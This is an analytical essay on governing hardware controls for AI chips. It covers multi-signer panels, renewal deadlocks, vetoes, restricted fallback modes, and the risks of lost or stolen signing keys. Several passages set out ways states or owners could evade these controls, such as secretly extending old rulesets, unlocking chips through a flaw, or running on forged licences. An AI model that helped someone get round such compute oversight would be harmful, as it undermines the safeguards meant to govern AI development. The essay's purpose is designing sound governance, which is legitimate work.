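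C has still prevented ruleset 8 from taking effect. An extension keeps the chips running under the old rules, which favours whoever prefers those rules, and it removes the deadline that might have forced an agreement. Spain's constitution similarly extends the old budget if parliament does not pass a new one, and the country ran on its 2023 budget through 2024 and 2025. The United States has no such rule, and many government agencies had to suspend work for 43 days in autumn 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. The American arrangement is more disruptive, but it puts more pressure on the parties to settle.

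Two blocs acting together could still coerce the third. If B and C both refused to extend ruleset 7, every chip would lock, and they could use that threat to make demands of A. They would lose the use of 400,000 chips and A would lose 600,000, so the threat would be believable even though carrying it out would hurt them too. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this kind of leverage, because it could force reluctant approvers to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

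The approvers could settle some of these demands in advance. Davidad suggests a rule that nobody may run a model with certain capabilities until every party to the agreement has received access to it. A bloc that had fallen behind would then have less reason to use renewals as a bargaining tool. But the leading bloc might not agree, because it would be giving up much of its advantage before facing any threat.

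### Agreeing to new rules and secretly keeping the old ones

If any single approver can extend a ruleset, the chips would stop only if all three blocs refused. That nearly eliminates hostage-taking, but it makes cheating easy. After all three blocs had signed ruleset 8, A could secretly extend ruleset 7 for chips in a hidden data centre, and those chips would have no way to detect that ruleset 8 existed.

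Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies, which the approvers could combine. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension. If two of the three blocs must sign, A needs another bloc's help. But each additional required signature reduces the number of refusals that would stop the chips. When the number of approvers is odd, requiring a bare majority balances the two dangers. With five approvers, it takes three to extend the old rules secretly and three to block an extension.

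The second remedy is to have chips attest to the ruleset they are running. Rollback protection would stop an owner from attesting to ruleset 8 and then going back to ruleset 7. But this remedy does not cover chips that A has falsely reported as lost.

The third option is to make conflicting signatures impossible. Each approver would store its private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record of it. Once A's device had signed ruleset 8 to start on 1 April, it would not sign an extension of ruleset 7 beyond that date.

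Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this third remedy to further research, and backups look particularly difficult. If A had two devices with the same key and separate records, it could sign ruleset 8 with one and the extension with the other. If A had only one device, an accident could destroy the key. The devices would also make it harder to recover from a mistake. If ruleset 8 had a serious bug, the approvers couldn't extend ruleset 7 while they fixed it. All of them would have to sign a new ruleset with the old contents.

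Requiring every extension to appear in a public log would also expose A's cheating to B and C. But the log's witnesses could then stop the chips by refusing to confirm extensions, so they would need to be as independent as the approvers.

### Letting chips fall back to a restricted mode

A baseline ruleset would make a renewal deadlock less harmful, because chips would switch to a restricted mode instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. The approvers could never take away the computation it allowed, so they could not, for instance, ban small AI models everywhere. If the baseline covered most uses other than research and development, the scheme might not need extensions.

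Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computation that a baseline could allow. The first is any work on a small cluster of chips. The size limit could roughly match the computing power a malicious group could get from ordinary chips anyway. The devices would have to verify their cluster's size and check that its outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger one.

The second is work that an authority has already approved as safe, such as running a particular AI model with particular safeguards or running a common scientific simulation. If the authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that serve AI users could run permanently without a licence, and only developers would need one. A renewal deadlock would then interrupt AI research but leave a hospital's approved diagnostic model running.

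The drawback is that the signers could not correct their mistakes. Somebody might discover years later that an approved model could help make a weapon, and a cluster that is harmless today might become dangerous as training methods improve.

A simpler fallback would slow every chip down, which requires no judgement about which computations are safe. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, in which chips drop to 1% of their performance when a licence expires. This would be hardest on the small users who pose the least danger. A hospital with eight chips would be left with less than a tenth of one chip's computing power. The owner of a million chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in nearly four months at an H100's peak rate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the level of any permanent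 fallback is hard to choose, because owners can ignore the rules if it is too generous, but a fallback that is too strict is hardly better than none.

### Limiting what the signers can do later

Signers may block a harmless activation because they fear what might follow. A bloc that would accept a meter might vote against it if the same panel could later add an off-switch. Some proposals try to prevent such deadlocks by limiting future rules.

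The strictest limit is what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Making updates voluntary would have much the same effect, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Owners would not have to worry that a future update might demand private data or shut down the chip.

A ratchet doesn't suit dormant features, because it only lets rules be loosened, and switching on a meter or a licence check tightens them. The manufacturer would have to sell chips with the features already on and let the signers turn them off. If the signers could not agree, the features would stay on, so a deadlock would favour supporters of regulation instead of its opponents. Buyers would also bear the cost and loss of privacy from the first day, which dormant features are meant to spare them. Aarne and Petrie object more generally that a ratchet rules out starting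 with permissive rules and tightening them if evidence of danger appears, which they think is often better.

A narrower approach prohibits particular kinds of rule, using the irreversible restrictions that Davidad wants updates to allow. This works best for a promise about something a chip can measure. The panel could promise, for example, that no licence would ever last less than 30 days. Chips would then reject a ruleset with shorter licences even if every approver had signed it.

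The promises that matter most to rival states are harder to write as code. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that future rulesets must not favour or harm particular states. A chip cannot determine whether a limit on a certain type of AI model is a safety measure or an attack on the one country that uses it. Even a precise promise has a drawback, because the signers might one day need the power they gave up. If licences had to last at least 30 days, for instance, the signers could not use shorter ones to make owners install an urgent change within a week.

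Petrie and colleagues suggest a middle way that needs no panel. An owner could commit its own devices to a ruleset for a fixed period, with no way to back out, and the devices could prove this to others. Two rival states could exchange such commitments, taking turns to commit a small part of their chips at a time so that neither had to trust the other completely at the start. If both promised to renew well before the commitments expired, a missed renewal would give the other side some warning.

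Each state would restrict only its own chips, so neither could activate a feature on the other's chips or stop them. But a state can decline to take part or let its commitment lapse. The arrangement might restrain two governments that each want the other to slow down, but it would not restrain a company or a third state that didn't want to slow down.

### An emergency route with fewer signatures

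An emergency route that requires extra signatures in return for a shorter wait makes a deadlock more likely. An emergency route meant to break a deadlock would need to require fewer signatures and have strict limits on what it could do.

A panel that normally requires three of five signatures could let any two signers turn on metering for 14 days. The meter would then switch itself off unless a third signer had confirmed the activation. Inspectors would get two weeks of readings, which might settle the disagreement. This exception should not cover licensing, because two signers could do serious damage in 14 days if they could stop the chips.

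The chips would have to enforce these limits. If they accepted one emergency activation after another, two signers could keep the meter on permanently, so chips might refuse a second one for 90 days after the first. The chips would also need to stop owners from speeding up the clock to make the meter switch off sooner. Usually the concern is that owners will slow the clock to make a licence last longer.

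The emergency route would also be more vulnerable to key theft. If each key again has a 5% chance of being stolen, thieves would have a 2.3% chance of getting at least two of the five, compared with 0.12% for at least three. The higher risk may be acceptable for a temporary meter.

A similar route could prevent a renewal deadlock. Any one approver might be able to extend each ruleset once, by 14 days. This would give negotiators two more weeks without letting anyone keep the old rules indefinitely. Some cheating would still be possible. In 14 days, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips running at an H100's peak rate could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for one large training run.

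### Treating the veto as the purpose

All these measures are based on the assumption that it is bad for the chips to stop. Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that if advanced AI could threaten everyone's survival, it may be reasonable to let development continue only while every major party consents. Under that view, an approver who refuses to renew is using the scheme as intended.

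Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* would require industrial AI chips to get signatures from all three international bodies every week, so any one body could pause AI by withholding its signature. Buterin argues that the ability to pause AI would do developers little harm until a critical moment arrived. This seems right if the bodies keep the pause for emergencies. But any of them could also use it in a dispute over trade or territory, and businesses would have to plan for that even if it never happened.

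Because the signatures are valid for every device, a body that refuses to sign would also stop the chips of the states that support it. This deters refusal less if those states have few chips, like bloc C in the example above.

Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be more practical if it applied only to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that serve users could run under a baseline ruleset that prevented research. A single refusal would then pause progress without cutting off existing services. Without a working baseline, the veto would let one party shut down services that people depend on.

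### A state that has freed its own chips

A veto is most dangerous when the state holding it no longer needs anyone's signature. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the restrictions from a very large number of its chips at once, then withholds its signature from everyone else. Refusing to sign normally hurts the state that refuses as well, but this state would lose nothing.

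If one state cheats and escapes the rules, the others cannot loosen theirs to catch up, because a new ruleset needs every approver's signature. If extensions also need every signature, the other states' chips will lock when the current ruleset expires. If a majority can extend it, their chips will keep running under the rules the cheating state has escaped. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might take drastic action to stop one state from gaining so much power. Even the possibility could make some states refuse to join.

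The approvers could add an escape clause that let all but one of them, acting together, lift the rules. If the approvers were three blocs, A, B and C, then B and C could lift the rules on their own chips if A cheated. But the chips could not check whether A had cheated, so B and C could also use the clause because they wanted to race ahead. A would lose its veto over loosening the rules, which may have been its reason for joining.

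An agreement based only on verification would avoid the problem, because the chips would report their activity but not block it. If one state broke the limits, the others could drop them too as soon as they found out. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable. However, everyone would still have unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could start a sudden and dangerous race. The same reasoning favours dormant metering and attestation over dormant licensing, because with metering and attestation a state could not stop anyone's chips by withholding its signature.

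Aarne and Petrie also use a simple two-sided model to estimate when breaking an agreement would benefit a side. They assign a value of 1 to the agreement and 0 to either losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is not worthwhile if the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the first defector's chance of winning is below 1. They suggest that an agreement could hold if winning is worth at most 1.5, the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, and the first defector's chance of winning is at most 75%. At those limits the product is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, slightly too high, but their appendix gives the last limit as 74%, which brings the product below 1. The result is sensitive to the assumed values. If winning were worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe were still 10%, the defector's chance of winning would have to be below 56%. The model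 also omits withheld signatures, because each side can only keep the agreement or break it. One way to include them is to raise the defector's chance of winning. If a state expected a 95% chance because it could lock its rival's chips, and the other values stayed at their original limits, the product would be about 1.28 and breaking the agreement would be worthwhile.

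## When keys are lost or stolen, or a signer ceases to exist

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its election because one of three trustees had lost his private key. Members had voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot, and decrypting the totals required all three trustees' keys. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the IACR's announcement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result.

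The association cancelled the election and held it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election*. Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that any two of the three keys would be enough this time. The original rule was meant to stop two trustees from secretly decrypting votes together, and the association gave up that protection to make another lockout less likely. It also adopted a fixed procedure for handling keys, according to heise online's *Key gone*.

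A panel that activates features in AI chips would use its keys to sign, not decrypt. Losing a decryption key makes existing data unreadable, but an activation message that the panel has already signed stays valid even if every signer then loses its key. However, the panel's keys would be harder to replace. The IACR could create new keys and ask its members to vote again, whereas a manufacturer that has permanently fixed five public keys in a million chips cannot change them after sale.

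No panel of signers for AI chips seems to exist yet, so the evidence here comes from elections, cryptocurrency, documentation for existing chips, published proposals and arithmetic.

### Noticing and replacing lost keys

Suppose each signer has a 2% chance per year of permanently losing its key, and that the losses are independent. Five years is a reasonable period to consider, since *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate that AI chips stop being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation appears.

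The chance that a given key survives five years is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of losing it is 9.6%. Under a 3-of-3 rule, all three keys have to survive, and the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.904³, or 26%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the quorum becomes unreachable only if the signers lose three or more keys:

10 × 0.096³ × 0.904² + 5 × 0.096⁴ × 0.904 + 0.096⁵ = 0.0076

That is 0.76%. If the panel replaces lost keys at the end of every year, it fails only if three or more keys disappear within the same year:

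10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.000078

Over five years this adds up to about 0.04%. The table gives five-year figures for several rules, assuming that replacing a key requires the same quorum as activation.

| Rule | Panel never replaces lost keys | Panel replaces lost keys every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.76% | 0.04% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.23% | 0.003% |
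| 5 of 9 | 0.07% | 0.0002% |

A group of five signers that replaces lost keys every year is less likely to fail than a group of nine that never does. Under the 3-of-3 rule, replacement makes no difference, because after one key is lost, the two remaining signers cannot approve a new one.

Key loss deserves at least as much attention as theft. *Paralysis Proofs*, by Zhang, Daian and colleagues, cites estimates that owners have lost the keys to about four million bitcoins, compared with 980,000 bitcoins stolen from exchanges.

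The panel can replace a lost key only if somebody notices that it is missing, which is difficult when the key may go unused for years. Besides rehearsals, the signers could use automated checks. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system for keys that an owner might use only once a year. The system divides each key among many custodians and continually assures the owner that they still hold their shares. With 100 custodians, any 67 of whom can sign, creating a backup takes ten seconds.

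### What each recovery method gives away

Every way of recovering from a loss also makes it easier to activate the features without the agreement the quorum is meant to guarantee.

Backups are the simplest method, but Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE* that they create new opportunities for theft. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing a key from any one site, and each of five signers keeps a second copy at another site. The chance of stealing a given key rises to 9.75%, and the chance of stealing at least three of the five rises from 0.12% to 0.80%. The risk of losing the quorum becomes tiny, because three signers would each have to lose both copies.

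Where the copies go also matters. Benaloh and colleagues describe three election trustees sitting round a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so a 3-of-3 rule in effect becomes 2-of-3. If three governments did this with signing keys, any two could activate the features without the third, and the chips would record the third government's signature as genuine.

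A panel can also appoint spare signers. Adding two to a 3-of-5 panel, while still requiring three signatures, would reduce the five-year risk of loss from 0.76% to 0.015% even without replacements. But thieves would have seven keys to choose from, and on the same 5% assumption their chance of reaching the quorum would roughly triple, to 0.38%. The two spare signers could also join one regular signer to activate a feature that the other four opposed. To prevent this, chips could ignore a spare key until the panel had cancelled the key it was meant to replace.

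With a threshold signature, the holders can redistribute the key without changing anything in the chips. Take three people who hold the shares 12, 4 and 9 of the secret 7, where any two can sign and all arithmetic is modulo 13. The shares lie on the line 7 + 5*x*. To refresh them, the holders add a random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*:

- Person 1's share becomes 12 + 4 = 16, which is 3 modulo 13.
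- Person 2's share becomes 4 + 8 = 12.
- Person 3's share becomes 9 + 12 = 21, which is 8 modulo 13.

The new line is 7 + 9*x*, so the secret is still 7. A thief who stole person 1's old share and person 3's new one would draw a line through 12 and 8 and get the wrong secret, 1. In practice each person would contribute a random line, so nobody would know the total. The holders can also give a newcomer the value at *x* = 4, or recover a lost share. All this works only if people delete their old shares.

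With a signature list, signers replace a key by signing a message that swaps one public key for another. Requiring more signatures for this than for an activation protects signers from expulsion but makes it harder to recover from lost keys. If replacing a key takes four of five signatures, losing any two keys in the same year leaves the panel unable to replace any key. The chance of this over five years is 1.9%. Activation would still work at first, but would fail if the panel lost too many more keys.

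### Removing a signer who does not answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to lower the number of required signatures only when a key-holder has really disappeared. The other key-holders publish a challenge on a blockchain. If the missing holder does not post a signed reply in time, the system lets the others act without that holder. A holder can reply without approving anything else, so a government that opposes an activation would keep its veto as long as it still had its key and replied.

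The procedure can still remove a signer that hasn't lost its keys. An attacker who seized a government's vault, or cut off its staff until the deadline passed, could take away the government's vote. Zhang and colleagues use a public blockchain because it is hard to prevent someone from posting there. A long deadline would also help, and could be several months for a dormant feature, but chips that need weekly signatures might stop working before the challenge ended.

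Lowering the quorum after a signer disappears can take away the remaining signers' power to block decisions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of four people who control a resource by majority, so that three must agree. If one person disappears, the remaining three must all agree, and each can block a decision. Requiring only a majority of those three would let any two overrule the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safe choice is to keep requiring three. A 3-of-5 panel that loses two signers faces the same choice, and if it kept the quorum at three, losing one more signer would make activation impossible.

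### A fallback key that works only after a delay

A panel could give emergency keys to somebody else and have the chips accept them only after the panel has signed nothing for a long time. Liquid, a network for transferring bitcoins, has used this method. Moving coins out of its shared wallet takes 11 of 15 signers. *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (Back, 2020) explains that any two of three emergency keys could also recover the coins if the network stopped for long enough. Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, held all three.

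The signers' equipment was supposed to restart the countdown before it ran out, but this sometimes happened too late because two parts of the system used different time settings. As a result, for 40 minutes in 2020, Blockstream alone could have used the emergency keys to move 870 of the roughly 2,000 bitcoins on the network, which normally took 11 signers. It did not use the keys. Fixing the fault properly meant updating the signers' HSMs by hand, which pandemic lockdowns had made almost impossible, so the network adopted a temporary software fix that cut the intended safety margin from 14 days to seven.

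Silence would be an even less reliable sign that the panel can no longer act if the feature is dormant, since the panel may have no reason to send anything for years. The panel would have to publish regular messages to show that it could still act. An owner who wanted the fallback keys to take over could block those messages from reaching the chips, so the chips would need proof from a public log that the panel had stopped publishing them.

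*Reactive Key Loss Protection in Blockchains* (Blackshear et al.) notes that an owner who has lost a key looks just like a thief, because neither can produce a signature. It proposes a waiting period in which an owner who still has the key can reject a false claim. A panel could use the same safeguard by letting the original quorum cancel any use of the fallback keys within, say, 90 days. It would also be safer if the fallback keys could only appoint new signers, not activate anything directly.

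### When a key is stolen

Petrie lists three threats to the systems outside the chip that issue licences. The table gives the main remedies Petrie suggests and a drawback of each.

| Threat | Effect on chips that need licences | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers destroy every copy of the keys | The chips stop permanently | Backups in several places | Thieves have more places to try |
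| Attackers steal the keys | The chips can run on unlimited forged licences | A quorum, and different keys for each batch of chips | The signers have more keys to look after |
| Someone cuts the connection to the chips | The chips stop when their licences run out | Licences that last for days, and delivery by satellite or disk | New rules and cancelled keys take longer to have effect |

One stolen key immediately weakens a 3-of-5 panel, because two signers who obtained it could do what normally takes three. A government whose key was stolen could also blame the thieves for a message it had secretly signed itself. The panel therefore has to cancel a stolen key quickly, but it can usually take longer to deal with a lost one.

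One quick way to revoke a stolen key would be to let each signer cancel its own key with a message signed by that key. A thief could send the same message, but that would only make the stolen key useless. The signer would then switch to a spare key whose public half was already in the chip. If the thief had enough keys to reach the quorum, cancelling them might come too late, because the thief could already have activated the feature or replaced the honest signers.

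Two existing designs for cancelling keys would not suit a dormant governance feature. Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation* describes processors for robots and other devices in which the product's manufacturer stores hashes of three public keys in fuses and can cancel two of them. Nobody can cancel the last one, or shut out a thief who steals it, so the chip always has a key it can start with. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes chips that also have room for three main keys but cannot start once all three are cancelled. If every governance key were cancelled, the chip should keep working with the feature off. Otherwise the panel could disable chips by cancelling their keys, a power buyers had not agreed to.

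The supply of spare keys also limits replacement. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes that a device without network access can only switch to keys that its maker provided in advance. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes slots that start blank, and a governance chip could use such slots for keys created after it was sold. The command to fill a slot would then need a quorum as strict as the one for replacing a signer, since anyone who could send it alone could create new signers.

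Cancelling a key works only on chips that receive the cancellation, and whether owners cooperate depends on the feature. Owners have good reason to install the cancellation if they fear a forged activation, but good reason to block it if they hope to run on forged licences. The panel could put the cancellation in the next genuine licence, but a chip with a supply of forged licences would never need that licence. A new generation of chips with new keys might then be the only complete remedy.

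Using different keys for different batches limits the damage from theft. If a million chips came in ten equal batches, thieves who collected a quorum of keys for one batch could command only 100,000 chips. This assumes that signers store each batch's keys separately, because a burglar who opened a vault holding keys for all ten batches would gain as much as before. Using separate keys also makes it more likely that at least one batch loses its quorum. If a 3-of-5 panel never replaced lost keys, and losses in different batches were independent, the chance of this over five years would be 7.4%, compared with 0.76% for a single set of keys.

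None of these measures helps when an attacker doesn't need the keys. In September 2026, someone used a software bug to create about 4,000 L-BTC, the tokens that represent bitcoins on Liquid. According to Narula's *liquid hack* (2026), nobody had compromised the signers' keys, and their systems seem to have worked as intended apart from the bug.

### Signers that change hands or disappear

A signer can also cease to exist while its key still works. Whoever takes over the key then takes over the signer's vote.

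If a manufacturer went bankrupt, the administrator in charge of its property might sell the signing equipment with the rest of the business. A buyer in another bloc could then acquire a vote on the panel. A takeover of a healthy company could have the same result. As a safeguard, the manufacturer could sign a message in advance that cancels its own key, lock the message, and divide the means of unlocking it among the other four signers so that any three could use it. However, those three could also use the message to expel a solvent manufacturer.

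A government that abolishes a regulator might split its work among several bodies. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to one new agency and nuclear research and weapons to another. If a commission like this had held a governance key, either successor could have claimed it. The choice would matter if the regulator's signature was meant to certify that an activation was lawful. Giving the key to a ministry that already controlled another signer would give one authority control of two signatures.

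A state that leaves the treaty keeps a working key unless the other states remove that key. Under a unanimous rule, it could keep blocking every change to an agreement it no longer belonged to. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own AI chips could also leave gradually, by producing chips without the shared controls, which would give the other states time to react. They suggest that states could spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. When they wrote in 2025, no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

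If a state splits in two, diplomats may take years to agree on its successor. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council within days in December 1991, but the UN refused to let Serbia and Montenegro automatically continue Yugoslavia's membership in 1992, and the country joined as a new member in 2000. While such a dispute lasted, the chips would accept a signature from whoever had the old state's key. If the old state had kept a copy of the key in each half of its territory, either half could sign on its behalf, even if the other objected.

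In each case, the panel has to decide whether the outgoing signer must agree to its replacement. OpenTitan requires the current owner's consent when a chip changes owners. The chip's maker can endorse the next owner, but it cannot unlock a chip that the current owner has left locked. This prevents the maker from taking the chip from its owner, but if the owner vanished without unlocking the chip, nobody could transfer it. On a governance panel, a similar rule would protect every signer from expulsion but make it impossible to replace one that had disappeared. As a compromise, the panel could require the outgoing signer's consent unless that signer failed to answer a public challenge for several months.

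The panel could avoid some disputes by naming successors in its founding agreement. A successor should create its own key, because nobody could prove that the previous holder had kept no copy of the old one.

### How each failure ends

The same accident can leave a dormant feature unchanged and shut down chips that depend on regular authorisation.

| What happens | Dormant feature with one-off activation | Chips under standing authorisation |
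|---|---|---|
| Too few keys remain for a quorum | The feature stays off permanently, or stays on if the panel had already activated it | The chips stop or fall back to a restricted mode when their last authorisation expires |
| Thieves get enough keys for a quorum | They can turn the feature on against the owners' wishes | They can authorise chips that the panel meant to stop |
| A signer disappears but a quorum remains | Activation is still possible, and the panel has time to choose a successor | The chips keep running, but any further loss is more urgent |
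| Messages cannot reach the chips | Activation has to wait | The chips stop when their licences run out |

A panel that lost its quorum after turning on a meter could never turn it off again. To guard against this, the panel could make each activation lapse after a few years unless renewed. The meter would then become dormant again if the panel collapsed, although an owner who disliked the meter would have a reason to block renewals.

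Under standing authorisation, if no new licences can be signed, owners have until their existing ones expire to prepare. Chandra and colleagues argue that a running AI system should never depend on being able to contact the people who govern it, so chips should check their licences locally. If the signing body collapsed, chips with 90-day licences could keep running for up to three months, which might be enough time to appoint new signers if the chips had a way to accept them.

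If the chips had no such method and no restricted mode, the loss would be permanent. A million chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. With a 0.76% chance of losing a 3-of-5 quorum over five years, the average loss would be about $230 million, and replacing lost keys every year would reduce it to about $12 million. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because the chips would be worth less by the time they stopped working. The manufacturer could also design the chips to stop needing licences after a set date, perhaps eight years after sale. By then they would probably be of little use for training the most advanced models, but a hospital or university could still use them.
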